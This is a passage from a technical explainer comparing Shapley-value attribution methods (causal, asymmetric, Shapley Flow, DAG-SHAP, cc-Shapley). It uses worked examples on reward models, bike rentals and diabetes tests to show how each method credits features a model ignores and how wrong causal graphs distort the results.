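- Fork: $X_2$ causes $X_1$ and also affects the output. Now $X_2$ is the season and $X_1$ the temperature, and the output is hotel occupancy.
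- Common cause: a hidden variable causes both features. A genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea in a model that predicts hours of sleep.
- Cycle: each feature affects the other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may also do.

The model needs only $x_2$, so $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ both equal $\beta x_2$, and $v(\emptyset)$ is zero. That leaves $v(\{1\}) = \beta m$, where $m$ is the average value of $X_2$ once $x_1$ is in the coalition. The Shapley formula then gives

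$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta m, \qquad \phi_2 = \beta x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta m$$

For marginal values, $m$ is always zero. For conditional values it is always $\alpha x_1$, since observing $x_1$ is informative about $X_2$ under all four graphs. For causal values it is $\alpha x_1$ in the chain and the cycle, where setting $X_1$ changes $X_2$, and zero in the fork and the common cause, where it does not.

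Another result is possible if one averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, as *asymmetric* Shapley values do. In the chain, $X_1$ then always comes first and gets the whole of $\beta\alpha x_1$ instead of half. Altogether there are three patterns of credit:

| Pattern | Credit for $x_1$, which the model ignores | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | $\beta x_2$ |
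| Even split | $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| Root cause | $\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2 - \alpha\beta x_1$ |

The variants produce them as follows:

| Graph | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Direct only | Even split | Even split | Root cause | Root cause |
| Fork | Direct only | Even split | Direct only | Direct only | Direct only |
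| Common cause | Direct only | Even split | Direct only | Even split | Direct only |
| Cycle | Direct only | Even split | Even split | Even split | Even split |

As a numerical example of the chain, suppose the model predicts 100 more rentals for each degree above the average temperature. Winter days are on average 8 degrees colder than the overall average. Today is a winter day but only 3 degrees colder, so the model predicts 300 fewer rentals than average. The direct-only pattern assigns all −300 to the temperature. The even split assigns −400 to the season and +100 to the temperature, and the root-cause pattern assigns −800 to the season and +500 to the temperature.

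Heskes and colleagues prefer a positive value for the temperature here, because the day is mild for winter. They appeal to norm theory, a psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. Marginal values give the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn and in winter, although that temperature is cold for autumn and warm for winter.

For detecting reliance, though, the season's −400 is a false positive, because changing only the season in the model's input would not change the prediction. The attribution is appropriate for finding which upstream causes drive the output, since winter lowers the predictions by lowering the temperature.

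Causal values can also make a bad model look better than it is. In the toy dataset, half of all answers are long, but 80% of the correct ones are. Suppose that correctness causes length, and that a reward model gives long answers 2 points and ignores correctness. For a correct, long answer, the marginal values are 0 for correctness and 1 for length. The causal values are 0.3 and 0.7, so the model appears to reward correctness.

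Reporting the direct and indirect effects separately solves this problem. The 0.3 for correctness is entirely indirect. An input that the model ignores has a direct effect of zero under any graph, because swapping its value never changes $f$.

### What the user has to supply

Causal Shapley values can be computed without a complete causal graph. The user sorts the features into groups and specifies the causal order of the groups. For each group with more than one feature, the user also specifies whether the features correlate because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. If they have a hidden common cause, setting one feature does not affect the others in the group. If they influence each other, setting one feature changes the distribution of the others just as observing it would. The R and Python package that *shapr* (2025) describes takes the same two inputs.

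Marginal and conditional values are the extreme cases, in which all the features form a single group. The values are marginal if the features share a hidden common cause and conditional if the features influence each other.

Heskes and colleagues tried their method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost, a model built from many small decision trees, on a time trend, two season variables and four weather variables. The causal order was trend, then season, then weather. They compared the predictions for 10 October and 3 December 2012, which were 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both days were about 13 degrees. Marginal values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature and hardly differed between the days. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season, while causal values credited both season and temperature.

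The authors find the causal explanation the most sensible, but this comparison has no known right answer. They say user studies should check whether such explanations meet people's needs. The comparison also gives no evidence about which method best detects reliance on the season.

Causal values also don't avoid off-distribution inputs. When the coalition contains only the temperature, the season keeps its usual distribution, so the model must predict rentals for freezing days in July. Like conditional values, causal values take more computation to estimate than marginal values.

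### Asymmetric Shapley values

Another way to use causal knowledge is to leave the value function alone and change how much each order of the features counts. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function and define

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\big[v(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi)\big]$$

where $S_\pi$ contains the features before $i$ in the order $\pi$ and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. Equal weights give ordinary Shapley values. Frye and colleagues mostly give weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about the output, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds once its causes are known. The opposite restriction, with effects first, favours immediate causes over root causes.

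These values satisfy all the Shapley axioms except symmetry, which Frye and colleagues drop on purpose. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information, so symmetry requires equal credit, but an analyst might want to give all the credit to the cause.

Asymmetric Shapley values can work with very little causal knowledge. One experiment used a neural network trained on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The network was 85% accurate, compared with 76% for always predicting the more common class. The only causal constraint was that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of any feature, and accounted for roughly 3% of the accuracy.

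Frye and colleagues explain that sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which come later in the causal order. This is useful for studying discrimination, but it does not show that the network responds to the input for sex. A network without that input could produce a similar result through the same four features.

In the toy example, asymmetric values are even more misleading than causal ones. For the reward model that scores length alone, they assign 0.6 to correctness and 0.4 to length, so most of the credit goes to a feature the model ignores.

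Asymmetric Shapley values can also miss an input that the model uses. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Flipping either input always flips the output, so the model uses both. If all four input combinations are equally likely and the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each input ¼. Adding an arrow of strength zero from $X_1$ to $X_2$ changes neither the data nor the causal values, but asymmetric values are then computed using only the order in which $X_1$ comes before $X_2$. Knowing $x_1$ alone leaves the average output at ½, so $X_1$ gets 0 and $X_2$ gets ½.

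Heskes and colleagues confirmed the jump with neural networks trained on XOR data with varying dependence between the inputs. As the dependence shrank to zero, causal values approached the marginal ones, while asymmetric values continued to split the credit unequally. Heskes and colleagues still think restricting the feature orders may suit features that follow a clear sequence in time.

### Giving credit to arrows

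Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, argue that methods that assign credit to features must ignore or divide either the direct or the indirect effects. They consider a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. Its inputs are the season, whether it is raining, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet, but it uses only the last two. Marginal values give the season no credit, while asymmetric values give it all the credit because it determines all the other variables in the example. Causal values divide the credit between the season and the variables it affects, so a feature can lose credit just because someone adds its effects to the graph.

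Shapley Flow divides the difference between a model's output for an input $x$ and its output for a reference input $x'$ among the arrows of the causal graph. Every variable starts at its reference value, and each arrow carries updated values from a cause to its effect. An arrow's credit is the average change in the output when its update arrives, over many sequences of updates. Removing one arrow at a time would not be enough. For example, if the output is 1 when either of two inputs is 1, and both are 1, removing either arrow alone doesn't change the output, so both arrows would get zero credit.

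Any boundary that separates the graph's root causes from its output defines what counts as "the model". Shapley Flow uses only sequences that give an arrow the same credit for every such boundary it crosses. The credits of the arrows crossing any such boundary add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

In the earlier example, the model uses temperature and ignores the season. If we assume for simplicity that the season fully determines the temperature, the arrow from season to temperature and the arrow from temperature to the model each get full credit, because they cross different boundaries. A direct arrow from season to the model gets none. An auditor can therefore use the arrows into the model to check for reliance and the other arrows to trace upstream causes.

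In June 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues objected in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that Shapley Flow lets only root causes contribute anything of their own. For example, today's temperature depends partly on the season and partly on chance, and they want the temperature to get credit for the part due to chance. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on one arrow at a time, fixing the value that a cause sends to one effect and leaving the cause's other arrows alone. It averages each arrow's contribution over orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of these averages over its outgoing arrows.

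Sun and colleagues compare DAG-SHAP with causal Shapley values on a small example. $X_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus another random number drawn the same way, and the output is the larger of the two. They explain the input $(1, 2)$ relative to an output of zero. Causal Shapley values give 3/4 to $X_1$ and 5/4 to $X_2$, while DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 and 1/2. When $X_1$ is 1, the expected value of $X_2$ is 3/2, so DAG-SHAP credits $X_2$ only with the 1/2 by which it exceeds that value.

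For $f = \beta x_2$ in the chain, DAG-SHAP gives the root-cause pattern, so the ignored feature again gets credit in total. The breakdown by arrow shows that none of this credit comes from its arrow into the model. The XOR objection still applies, though less strongly. Adding the zero-strength arrow changes the attributions from ¼ and ¼ to 1/6 and 1/3.

The experiments in the same paper compare each method with a benchmark attribution. For a neural network on a synthetic dataset with four features, the mean absolute error was 6.84 for DAG-SHAP, 19.80 for marginal values, 31.02 for conditional values, 58.75 for causal values and 78.92 for asymmetric values. DAG-SHAP also came closest to the benchmark on two real datasets about income. But Sun and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, by splitting upstream features into one copy per arrow, computing asymmetric causal values for the copies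 and adding them up. The benchmark rests on most of the reasoning behind DAG-SHAP, so the results are good evidence that the algorithm computes what its designers intended, but not that it detects reliance better than marginal values do.

### Suppressor variables

Some attribution methods replace the model's output with the target, the quantity that the model is supposed to predict. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, motivate theirs with a simulated blood test. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to find out whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$), but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Glucose therefore depends on both the carbohydrates in the breakfast, $C$, and diabetes:

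$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, $C$ averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so $C$ alone is no help in predicting $Y$. Together with the glucose reading it helps a great deal. The best possible prediction is approximately

$$P(Y=1 \mid G, C) \approx \sigma\big(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109)\big)$$

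where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. At a glucose level of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% for a patient with $C = 20$ but below 4% for a patient with $C = 60$, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading.

Conditional Shapley values for this predictor are negative when carbohydrate intake is high, so a careless reader could conclude that eating a lot of carbohydrates protects against diabetes.

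A feature like $C$ is a *suppressor variable*. It improves predictions by removing noise from another feature, even if it is unrelated to the target by itself. Definitions in the statistical literature partly contradict each other. Martin and Haufe define a suppressor as a feature connected to the target by a path that contains a collider. Glucose is the collider here, because both breakfast and diabetes affect it. Among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, although breakfast and diabetes are unrelated among patients in general.

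One simple remedy is to measure how well each feature predicts the target by itself. This gives $C$ zero, but it misses features that matter only in combination, such as the inputs of XOR. (Martin and Haufe's own example, the product of two independent fair binary variables, does not work as stated, because each of those variables does predict the product.)

Another candidate is do-Shapley, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022. It measures how much each feature contributes to causing the target $Y$. Sun and colleagues explain that it uses $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, whereas causal Shapley values use the model's output in place of $Y$. Some writers use the name do-Shapley for causal Shapley values. In this simulation, neither eating breakfast nor changing someone's glucose level gives them diabetes, so do-Shapley gives zero to both features. This is correct about the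 causes of diabetes, but it treats glucose as irrelevant even though the doctor needs that measurement.

### How cc-Shapley works

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley", treats the feature under study differently from the other features in the coalition. It *observes* the feature under study and *sets* the others, which they call the context. The importance of feature $X_j$ in the context $S$ is

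$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

and the cc-Shapley value averages this over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. Observing $X_j$ lets a symptom such as glucose count as evidence of its cause. Setting the context removes the arrows into the context features, so the calculation never selects cases by the value of a collider.

In the breakfast example, setting a patient's glucose level changes neither the breakfast nor the diabetes, so carbohydrate intake remains uninformative about diabetes and its cc-Shapley value is zero. For glucose, the context is carbohydrate intake, which has no causes in the graph, so setting it is the same as observing it. Glucose's term is therefore $\sigma(0.4(G - 0.4C - 109)) - 0.15$. The calculation still uses the information about breakfast but counts it toward glucose's value. More generally, Martin and Haufe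 prove that a feature has a value of zero if the graph contains no open path between it and the target.

The feature under study has a special role, so the values no longer satisfy symmetry and need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. The method also needs more causal knowledge than causal Shapley values do. The graph has to include the target, the calculation assumes no hidden common causes, and the user normally has to estimate an equation for every variable. The user then has to fit two predictive models to simulated data for each combination of feature and context, which becomes impractical with many features.

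Martin and Haufe tested the approach in three further settings:

- They generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and a target, and looked at how adding $X_2$ as context changed the regression coefficient of $X_1$. Where $X_2$ acted mostly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its value without context, while setting it left the coefficient the same. An algorithm recovered the causal graphs from the data, which was possible because the systems were linear with non-Gaussian noise.
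- They simulated patients whose body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, with glucose and average blood sugar as the other features. Ordinary Shapley values for the target made a high body mass index look protective. The cc-Shapley values made it look harmful, which is how they had constructed the simulation.
- They used laboratory measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph, and predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the others. Taken alone, a high level of the protein PKC goes with slightly more PKA. Ordinary Shapley values gave PKC a mixed or even negative role, whereas cc-Shapley kept the slight positive one.

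The simulations have a known right answer, so they support the claim that the method removes collider bias when the graph is correct. The protein result is weaker evidence because Martin and Haufe judged it mainly by its agreement with the association of each protein alone, and they computed the values on data simulated from a model fitted to the published graph.

### Relevance to the target is not reliance

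Martin and Haufe also computed causal Shapley values for a model trained on the breakfast data. High carbohydrate intake got negative values, which they count as an error. For detecting reliance, however, negative values are correct, because a good predictor's output falls from 96% to below 4% when carbohydrate intake rises from 20 to 60 and glucose stays at 125. The model therefore relies heavily on carbohydrate intake, even though the cc-Shapley value of that feature is zero.

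This reliance could matter if the clinic started enforcing the fast but recorded what patients *usually* eat for breakfast. A patient with diabetes could then have a fasting glucose level of 125 and a recorded intake of 60, and the model would estimate the probability of diabetes at below 4%. An auditor who used only cc-Shapley would have no warning that the model depends on the intake column.

Carbohydrate intake gets a value of zero because Martin and Haufe use their formula to explain $Y$ instead of the model's output. They note that one can apply the formula to the output too. Carbohydrate intake then gets a non-zero value, because the output still changes with $C$ when glucose is set to a fixed level. They prefer to explain $Y$ because they want to know which features are relevant in the process that produced the data.

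cc-Shapley values for the target can also credit a feature that the model ignores, because they do not depend on any particular trained model. Spurious features can get non-zero values too. For example, if length and correctness share a common cause, such as a careful writer, cc-Shapley credits length. The method removes associations created by conditioning on colliders, but many spurious features arise in other ways.

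The table compares the methods by the question each one addresses and by what happens to an input that the model ignores.

| Method | Question answered | Causal knowledge needed | Credit for an input the model ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | How does the output depend on the model's own inputs? | None | Zero |
| Conditional Shapley values | What does knowing this feature reveal about the output? | None | Usually non-zero if it correlates with an input the model uses |
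| Causal Shapley values | How does the output change if someone sets this feature in the world? | A partial causal order, and the reason for correlations within each group | Non-zero if it causes an input the model uses, but the direct effect is zero |
| Asymmetric Shapley values (conditional) | What does this feature reveal once its causes are known? | A partial causal order | Non-zero if it reveals something about a used input that does not come before it in the causal order |
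| Shapley Flow | Along which arrows does a change from the reference input reach the output? | A full causal graph of the features | Zero on the arrow into the model; can be non-zero on arrows to inputs the model uses |
| DAG-SHAP | How much does each feature add beyond what its causes passed on, and along which arrows? | A full causal graph without cycles | Zero on the arrow into the model; the feature's total can be non-zero |
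| do-Shapley | How much does this feature contribute to causing the target? | A causal graph that includes the target | Does not depend on the model; non-zero if the feature affects the target |
| cc-Shapley | How informative is this feature about the target, without collider bias? | A causal graph that includes the target, normally with estimated equations and no hidden common causes | Does not depend on the model; can be non-zero if the feature is associated with the target |

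## What the causal graph must get right

Causal Shapley values fill in left-out features using a graph that the user supplies, so a mistake in the graph can change the attributions even when the model and data stay the same. A small example with answer quality and answer length shows how large the changes can be.

### One answer and two reward models

Let $Q$ be the quality of an answer and $L$ its length. They are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Model A scores answers by quality alone ($f = Q$), and model B by length alone ($f = L$). We want to explain each model's score for an answer with $Q = 1$ and $L = 2$, which is fairly good and very long.

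For model A, three of the four coalition values are the same under every variant: $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(\{Q\}) = 1$ and $v(\{Q,L\}) = 1$. The variants differ only in $v(\{L\})$, the average quality when the coalition contains only length. Call this $m$. The Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-m) = 1 - \tfrac{m}{2}, \qquad \phi_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(m-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{m}{2}$$

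For model B, $v(\{L\})$ and $v(\{Q,L\})$ both equal 2, and the open question is the average length when the coalition contains only quality. Call this $n$. Then

$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{n}{2}, \qquad \phi_L = 2 - \tfrac{n}{2}$$

Marginal values do not depend on the correlation, so $m$ and $n$ are both 0. Conditional values depend on it in both directions, so $m = 0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ and $n = 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. Causal values depend on it only in the direction of the arrow. If quality causes length, setting the length leaves quality at its average, so $m = 0$, but setting the quality changes the length, so $n = 0.8$.

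| Value function | $m$ | Model A: credit for ($Q$, $L$) | $n$ | Model B: credit for ($Q$, $L$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Conditional | 1.6 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 | (0.4, 1.6) |
| Causal, $Q$ causes $L$ | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | (0.4, 1.6) |
| Causal, $L$ causes $Q$ | 1.6 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Causal, only a common cause | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) |

Suppose quality causes length, because good answers need more explanation. A user who instead draws the arrow from length to quality gets a false alarm for model A. Length receives an attribution of 0.8, four times as much as quality, although the model ignores length.

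Model B ignores quality, but the correct graph moves 0.4 of the 2 points of credit from length to quality. The reversed graph, though wrong about the causal structure, is right about the model's reliance: it has no arrow from quality to length, so it gives quality no credit. An ignored feature gets such credit through a path in the user's graph, whether or not that path exists in the world.

Both false positives are indirect effects, so reporting direct effects separately removes them here too. But the size of the direct effect still depends on the graph. For model B, the direct effect of length is 1.6 under one arrow and 2 under the other.

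### Four assumptions

Interpreting causal Shapley values as effects in the world requires assuming that the graph's arrows point the right way, the graph omits no common causes, the observed data determine the effects of interventions, and the estimates of those effects are accurate.

**Arrow directions.** A reversed arrow is often impossible to detect from the data. In the example, $L = 0.8Q + \varepsilon$ and $Q = 0.8L + \varepsilon$, each with a noise variance of 0.36, generate exactly the same distribution. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the kind of error this can cause with a model of salaries. Conditional values for education let a person's degree change the distribution of their age, although getting a degree does not affect age. Causal values avoid this error if the arrow runs from age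 to education, but repeat it if the arrow is reversed.

**The graph must include common causes.** Suppose careful writers produce answers that are better and longer, and one extra unit of quality adds only 0.4 units of length, so the true value of $n$ is 0.4. The writer's care accounts for the rest of the correlation. The causal values for model B are then (0.2, 1.8). A user whose graph contains only the arrow from quality to length would estimate a slope of 0.8 from the data and report (0.4, 1.6), which doubles the credit for quality.

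An effect is **identifiable** if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine its value. Adding the careful writer to the graph as an unobserved cause makes the graph correct, but the user still can't determine whether the effect of quality on length is 0.8, 0.4 or 0, because all three are compatible with a correlation of 0.8, however many answers the dataset contains.

An observed common cause is easier to deal with. In the salary example, age affects both education and salary, and Parafita and colleagues derive

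$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(E = e)] = \mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E = e, A]\big]$$

where $Y$ is salary, $E$ is education and $A$ is age. In other words, one finds the average salary at each age among people with education $e$, then averages over the ages in the whole population. This is impossible if nobody recorded age.

Computing do-Shapley values requires an identifiable effect for every coalition of features. An existing algorithm can check one coalition at a time, but a user might discover an unidentifiable effect only after hours of computation. Witter and colleagues prove that the effects of all coalitions are identifiable if and only if the effect of intervening on each single feature is identifiable. With 20 features, this requires 20 checks instead of more than a million. The checks take the graph as given, so they can't detect a common cause that the user left out.

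Even with the right graph, the user has to estimate how features depend on their causes. Heskes and colleagues fit a multivariate normal distribution to the training data. This distribution is exactly right for the example above, but it would be wrong if, say, length rose with quality only up to a point. Parafita and colleagues assume that every combination of feature values has a positive probability, because the data contain no evidence about the effects of a combination that never occurs.

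In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) measured such errors for a related attribution method. Ordinary integrated gradients add up the model's gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input. The causal version also gives a feature's causes indirect credit, using the gradients of a second model that predicts each feature from its causes. In simulations, the indirect effects from this second model were compared with those from the true equations. The median relative error was about 29% when the graph included both causes of a feature. When the graph omitted one, the error rose to 74% for features whose causes interact and 79% for features with purely linear equations.

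### Groups of features instead of a full graph

Few users can draw every arrow in the causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues let users instead put features into groups and list the groups in causal order. Users also flag each group with several features as *confounded* if its members share a hidden cause, or as *mutually interacting* if they influence each other.

To compute $v(S)$, the algorithm fixes the features in the coalition and goes through the groups in causal order. It draws the missing features of each group given the values already fixed or drawn in earlier groups. The flag determines what happens when the coalition contains some members of the same group. In a confounded group, the algorithm ignores their values. In a mutually interacting group, it draws the missing members given those values. As a formula, with $\tau$ for a group and $pa(\tau)$ for the features that cause it,

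$$P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(x_S)) = \prod_{\tau\ \text{confounded}} P(X_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid X_{pa(\tau) \cap \bar S},\, x_{pa(\tau) \cap S}) \times \prod_{\tau\ \text{interacting}} P(X_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid X_{pa(\tau) \cap \bar S},\, x_{pa(\tau) \cap S},\, x_{\tau \cap S})$$

If quality and length form a single group, the flag alone determines whether the attributions are marginal or conditional. For model A, when the coalition contains only length, the algorithm under the confounded flag draws quality from its usual distribution, with mean 0, and length gets no credit, as in the marginal row of the table. Under the interacting flag, it draws quality from answers with $L = 2$, whose mean quality is 1.6, and length gets 0.8, as in the conditional row.

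In the bike-rental study, Heskes and colleagues flagged the two season variables as confounded. They treated the four weather variables as mutually interacting because they had "no clue" how to represent the relations among them. This may be reasonable for weather, but as a default it brings the false alarms of conditional values into the group.

Their formula draws the missing members of a confounded group jointly, which preserves the correlation between them, but their pseudocode draws them independently. This makes no difference for a linear model. For a model that multiplies quality by length, however, the average output is 0.8 with joint draws and 0 with independent ones, so independent draws would raise the total credit for the example answer from 1.2 to 2.

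Users who group features don't need to draw arrows within a group, but they still have to order the groups correctly. The formula also treats any correlation between an earlier and a later group as an effect of the earlier one. A hidden common cause of two features in different groups therefore produces the same error as in the careful-writer example.

### Do marginal and conditional values stand in for a graph?

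Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that the dispute between marginal and conditional values comes from missing causal information. In his analysis, marginal values ignore the unknown causal links among the features and keep only the known links from each feature to the model, while conditional values treat every correlation as a causal link in both directions. He concludes that conditional values conflate correlation with causation and that users should prefer marginal values.

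His main evidence is a calculation with two features. He computes attributions with an arrow from the first feature to the second, then with the arrow reversed. The average of the two results equals the conditional values.

The quality and length example confirms the arithmetic. Rozenfeld uses asymmetric values, which add the cause first and the effect second. For model A, they are (1, 0) if quality causes length and (−0.6, 1.6) if length causes quality. Their average is (0.2, 0.8), which matches the conditional row. The match would hold whatever the arrows meant, because the Shapley formula for two features averages over the two possible orders, and each graph supplies one of them.

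The causal values of Heskes and colleagues give a different result because they use both orders under each graph. For model A, the two graphs give (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8), which average to (0.6, 0.4). For model B, the average is (0.2, 1.8). Both averages are exactly halfway between the marginal and conditional values, so whether conditional values average over the possible arrows depends on the causal method used.

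The flags imply a version of the claim that doesn't depend on this choice. If someone wants to know about effects in the world and has no graph, choosing conditional values amounts to flagging all the features as interacting, and choosing marginal values amounts to flagging them all as confounded. If quality causes length, marginal values are wrong about these effects for model B, because they give quality 0 even though raising an answer's quality would raise its score.

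Marginal values, though, measure reliance directly, because overwriting a model's input requires no causal knowledge. Rozenfeld accepts that they have a practical weakness, since computing them may require the model's output for implausible inputs, such as a 15-year-old with a driving licence. He calls conditional values "fundamentally flawed", which is fair if someone interprets them as effects, but too harsh if someone only wants to know what can be inferred about the output from a feature.

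### Trying several graphs

An auditor who is unsure of the graph can compute the attributions under each plausible one. In the example, the credit for length in model B is between 1.6 and 2 under every graph in the table, so the auditor can conclude that length matters without knowing which graph is right. In model A it ranges from 0 to 0.8, so the auditor can't tell from these totals whether the model uses length.

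Banerjee, Paul and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19* (2022). They trained boosted decision trees to predict COVID-19 case rates in US counties from 13 inputs, including population density, income, average commute and the share of non-white residents. They computed causal Shapley values under three main partial orderings, with three more in a supplement. One started with the non-white share, another with employment and unemployment, and a third with the share of senior citizens.

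On the East Coast in the first half of 2020, the non-white share had the largest attribution under all three main orderings. Density and commute came next, but switched places depending on the ordering. On the West Coast, the employed share was in the top three under two orderings but was less important under the other. Banerjee and colleagues also shuffled the groups of the first ordering into 20 random sequences. The attributions of the three most important inputs hardly changed, while those of the less important ones varied widely.

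They take this stability as a sign that the method is less subjective than it looks. It does suggest that the top of the ranking doesn't depend much on the order of the groups. But a stable ranking isn't evidence that the orderings are right, because an input that the model uses heavily has a large direct effect under any ordering, as length does in model B. Every ordering would also omit a common cause that isn't among the 13 inputs. Some of the reasons for the orderings are only associations. For example, one ordering has the share of senior citizens causing the non-white share because older people are less likely to be non-white.

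Candidate graphs can also come from a language model. In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to assess the simple causal graph behind Frye and colleagues' census experiment. Its output described the graph as unrealistic and proposed 26 arrows among the 12 features, such as one from education to occupation. Lee and colleagues used the new graph but said they made no causal claim for it.

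### Learning the graph from data

Algorithms for causal discovery try to infer the arrows from the data. In *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur mentions a study of tunnel-boring machines by Wang, Zhang and Fu, who learned a full graph with the DirectLiNGAM algorithm and used it to compute causal Shapley values. DirectLiNGAM assumes that relations are linear and that the noise is not normally distributed, and it uses the shape of the noise to find the direction of an arrow. It therefore can't find the direction in the quality and length data, where everything is normal. Other algorithms look for features that become independent after controlling for a third, so they can't find the direction from two features alone.

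*Causal SHAP* (2025), by Ng and colleagues, also learns the graph from data but uses it differently. It multiplies the usual Shapley weights for feature $i$ by

$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}$$

where $W_i$ is the feature's estimated total causal effect on the target. A feature with no causal path to the target gets a weight of zero, and hence no credit.

This rule is unsuitable for finding spurious features. If a feature plays no part in making an answer right, a correct graph has no path from it to the target. *Causal SHAP* would then assign length zero credit in model B, even though the model's score depends only on length. A more accurate graph makes the problem worse, because it removes mistaken paths that might have given a spurious feature some credit.

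### Estimators that take the graph as given

Earlier do-Shapley calculations required a separate formula for each coalition, and often separate models to estimate the terms in each formula. In *Practical do-Shapley*, Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model on the data and simulate every intervention in it. If an effect is identifiable and the trained model reproduces the data distribution exactly, the simulation gives the correct effect even if the model's equations differ from the real ones.

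This guarantee holds only if the graph is correct. Such a model, trained on the quality and length data, would fit perfectly with the arrow in either direction, so a good fit is no evidence for the graph. With the arrow reversed, the model would imply that making an answer longer improves its quality.

Parafita et al. and Witter et al. also use the graph to save computation. If quality affects model B's score only through length, then setting both features has the same effect as setting length alone, so one calculation covers both coalitions. Witter et al. enumerate the sets of equivalent coalitions, which number between $d$ and $2^d$ depending on the graph, and compute exact values from one member of each set. A missing arrow can make two coalitions look equivalent when they are not, so the attributions may be wrong even though they are exact for the given graph.

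### How much a wrong graph changes the results

Two studies from 2026 damaged a graph on purpose and measured the effect on the attributions. Michiels and colleagues did so for causal integrated gradients, using simulated gene-expression data in which the true regulatory network is known. They removed, reversed or added arrows and scored how well the attributions recovered the transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) that drive the simulated cells' development. The score was 97.8 with the true graph. Changes to the arrows among the core regulatory genes had these effects:

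| Share of arrows changed | Arrows removed | Arrows reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more damage than removing half of them. Similar changes among background genes, which play no part in the cells' development, left the score between 96 and 98. In a second simulation, with 100 to 1,000 features and known causal effects, removing or reversing arrows again did substantial damage, and adding them again did little.

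Lee and colleagues tested their method, which resembles asymmetric Shapley values, on the census graph. Many deletions or additions of a single arrow changed the list of attributions by less than 5% of its original size, even though the randomly chosen additions included absurd ones, such as an arrow from marital status to race. Removing the most influential arrows or cutting the graph in half changed the attributions more. They did not test reversed arrows. They also had no true graph to compare against, so they could measure how far the attributions moved but not whether they got worse.

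Neither study tested causal Shapley values, and Michiels and colleagues scored the recovery of upstream causes rather than the detection of reliance. Still, the damage from reversed arrows is consistent with the calculation for model A, where reversing one arrow moved most of the credit to a feature the model ignores.

The finding that false arrows do little harm may not hold when the graph omits a real cause. Michiels and colleagues suggest that a false arrow matches no real dependency, so the model that predicts each feature from its causes learns a weight near zero for it. But if quality and length correlate only because both depend on the writer's care, which is unobserved, a false arrow from quality to length gets a weight of 0.8, and model B appears to reward quality.

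## Experiments on models with planted spurious features

The formula of a two-input toy model shows which features it relies on, but a neural network with millions of parameters has no such readable formula. A surprising attribution could therefore mean that the network relies on an unexpected feature or that the attribution method made an error. To tell these apart, researchers plant a spurious feature in the training data, confirm by a direct test that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attributions reveal it.

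### How planting a feature creates ground truth

Suppose a network has to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. The experimenters paste a hospital tag onto every training image of the pre-puberty group and onto no others. The tag identifies this group perfectly in the training data, and it is probably easier to learn than the shape of the bones.

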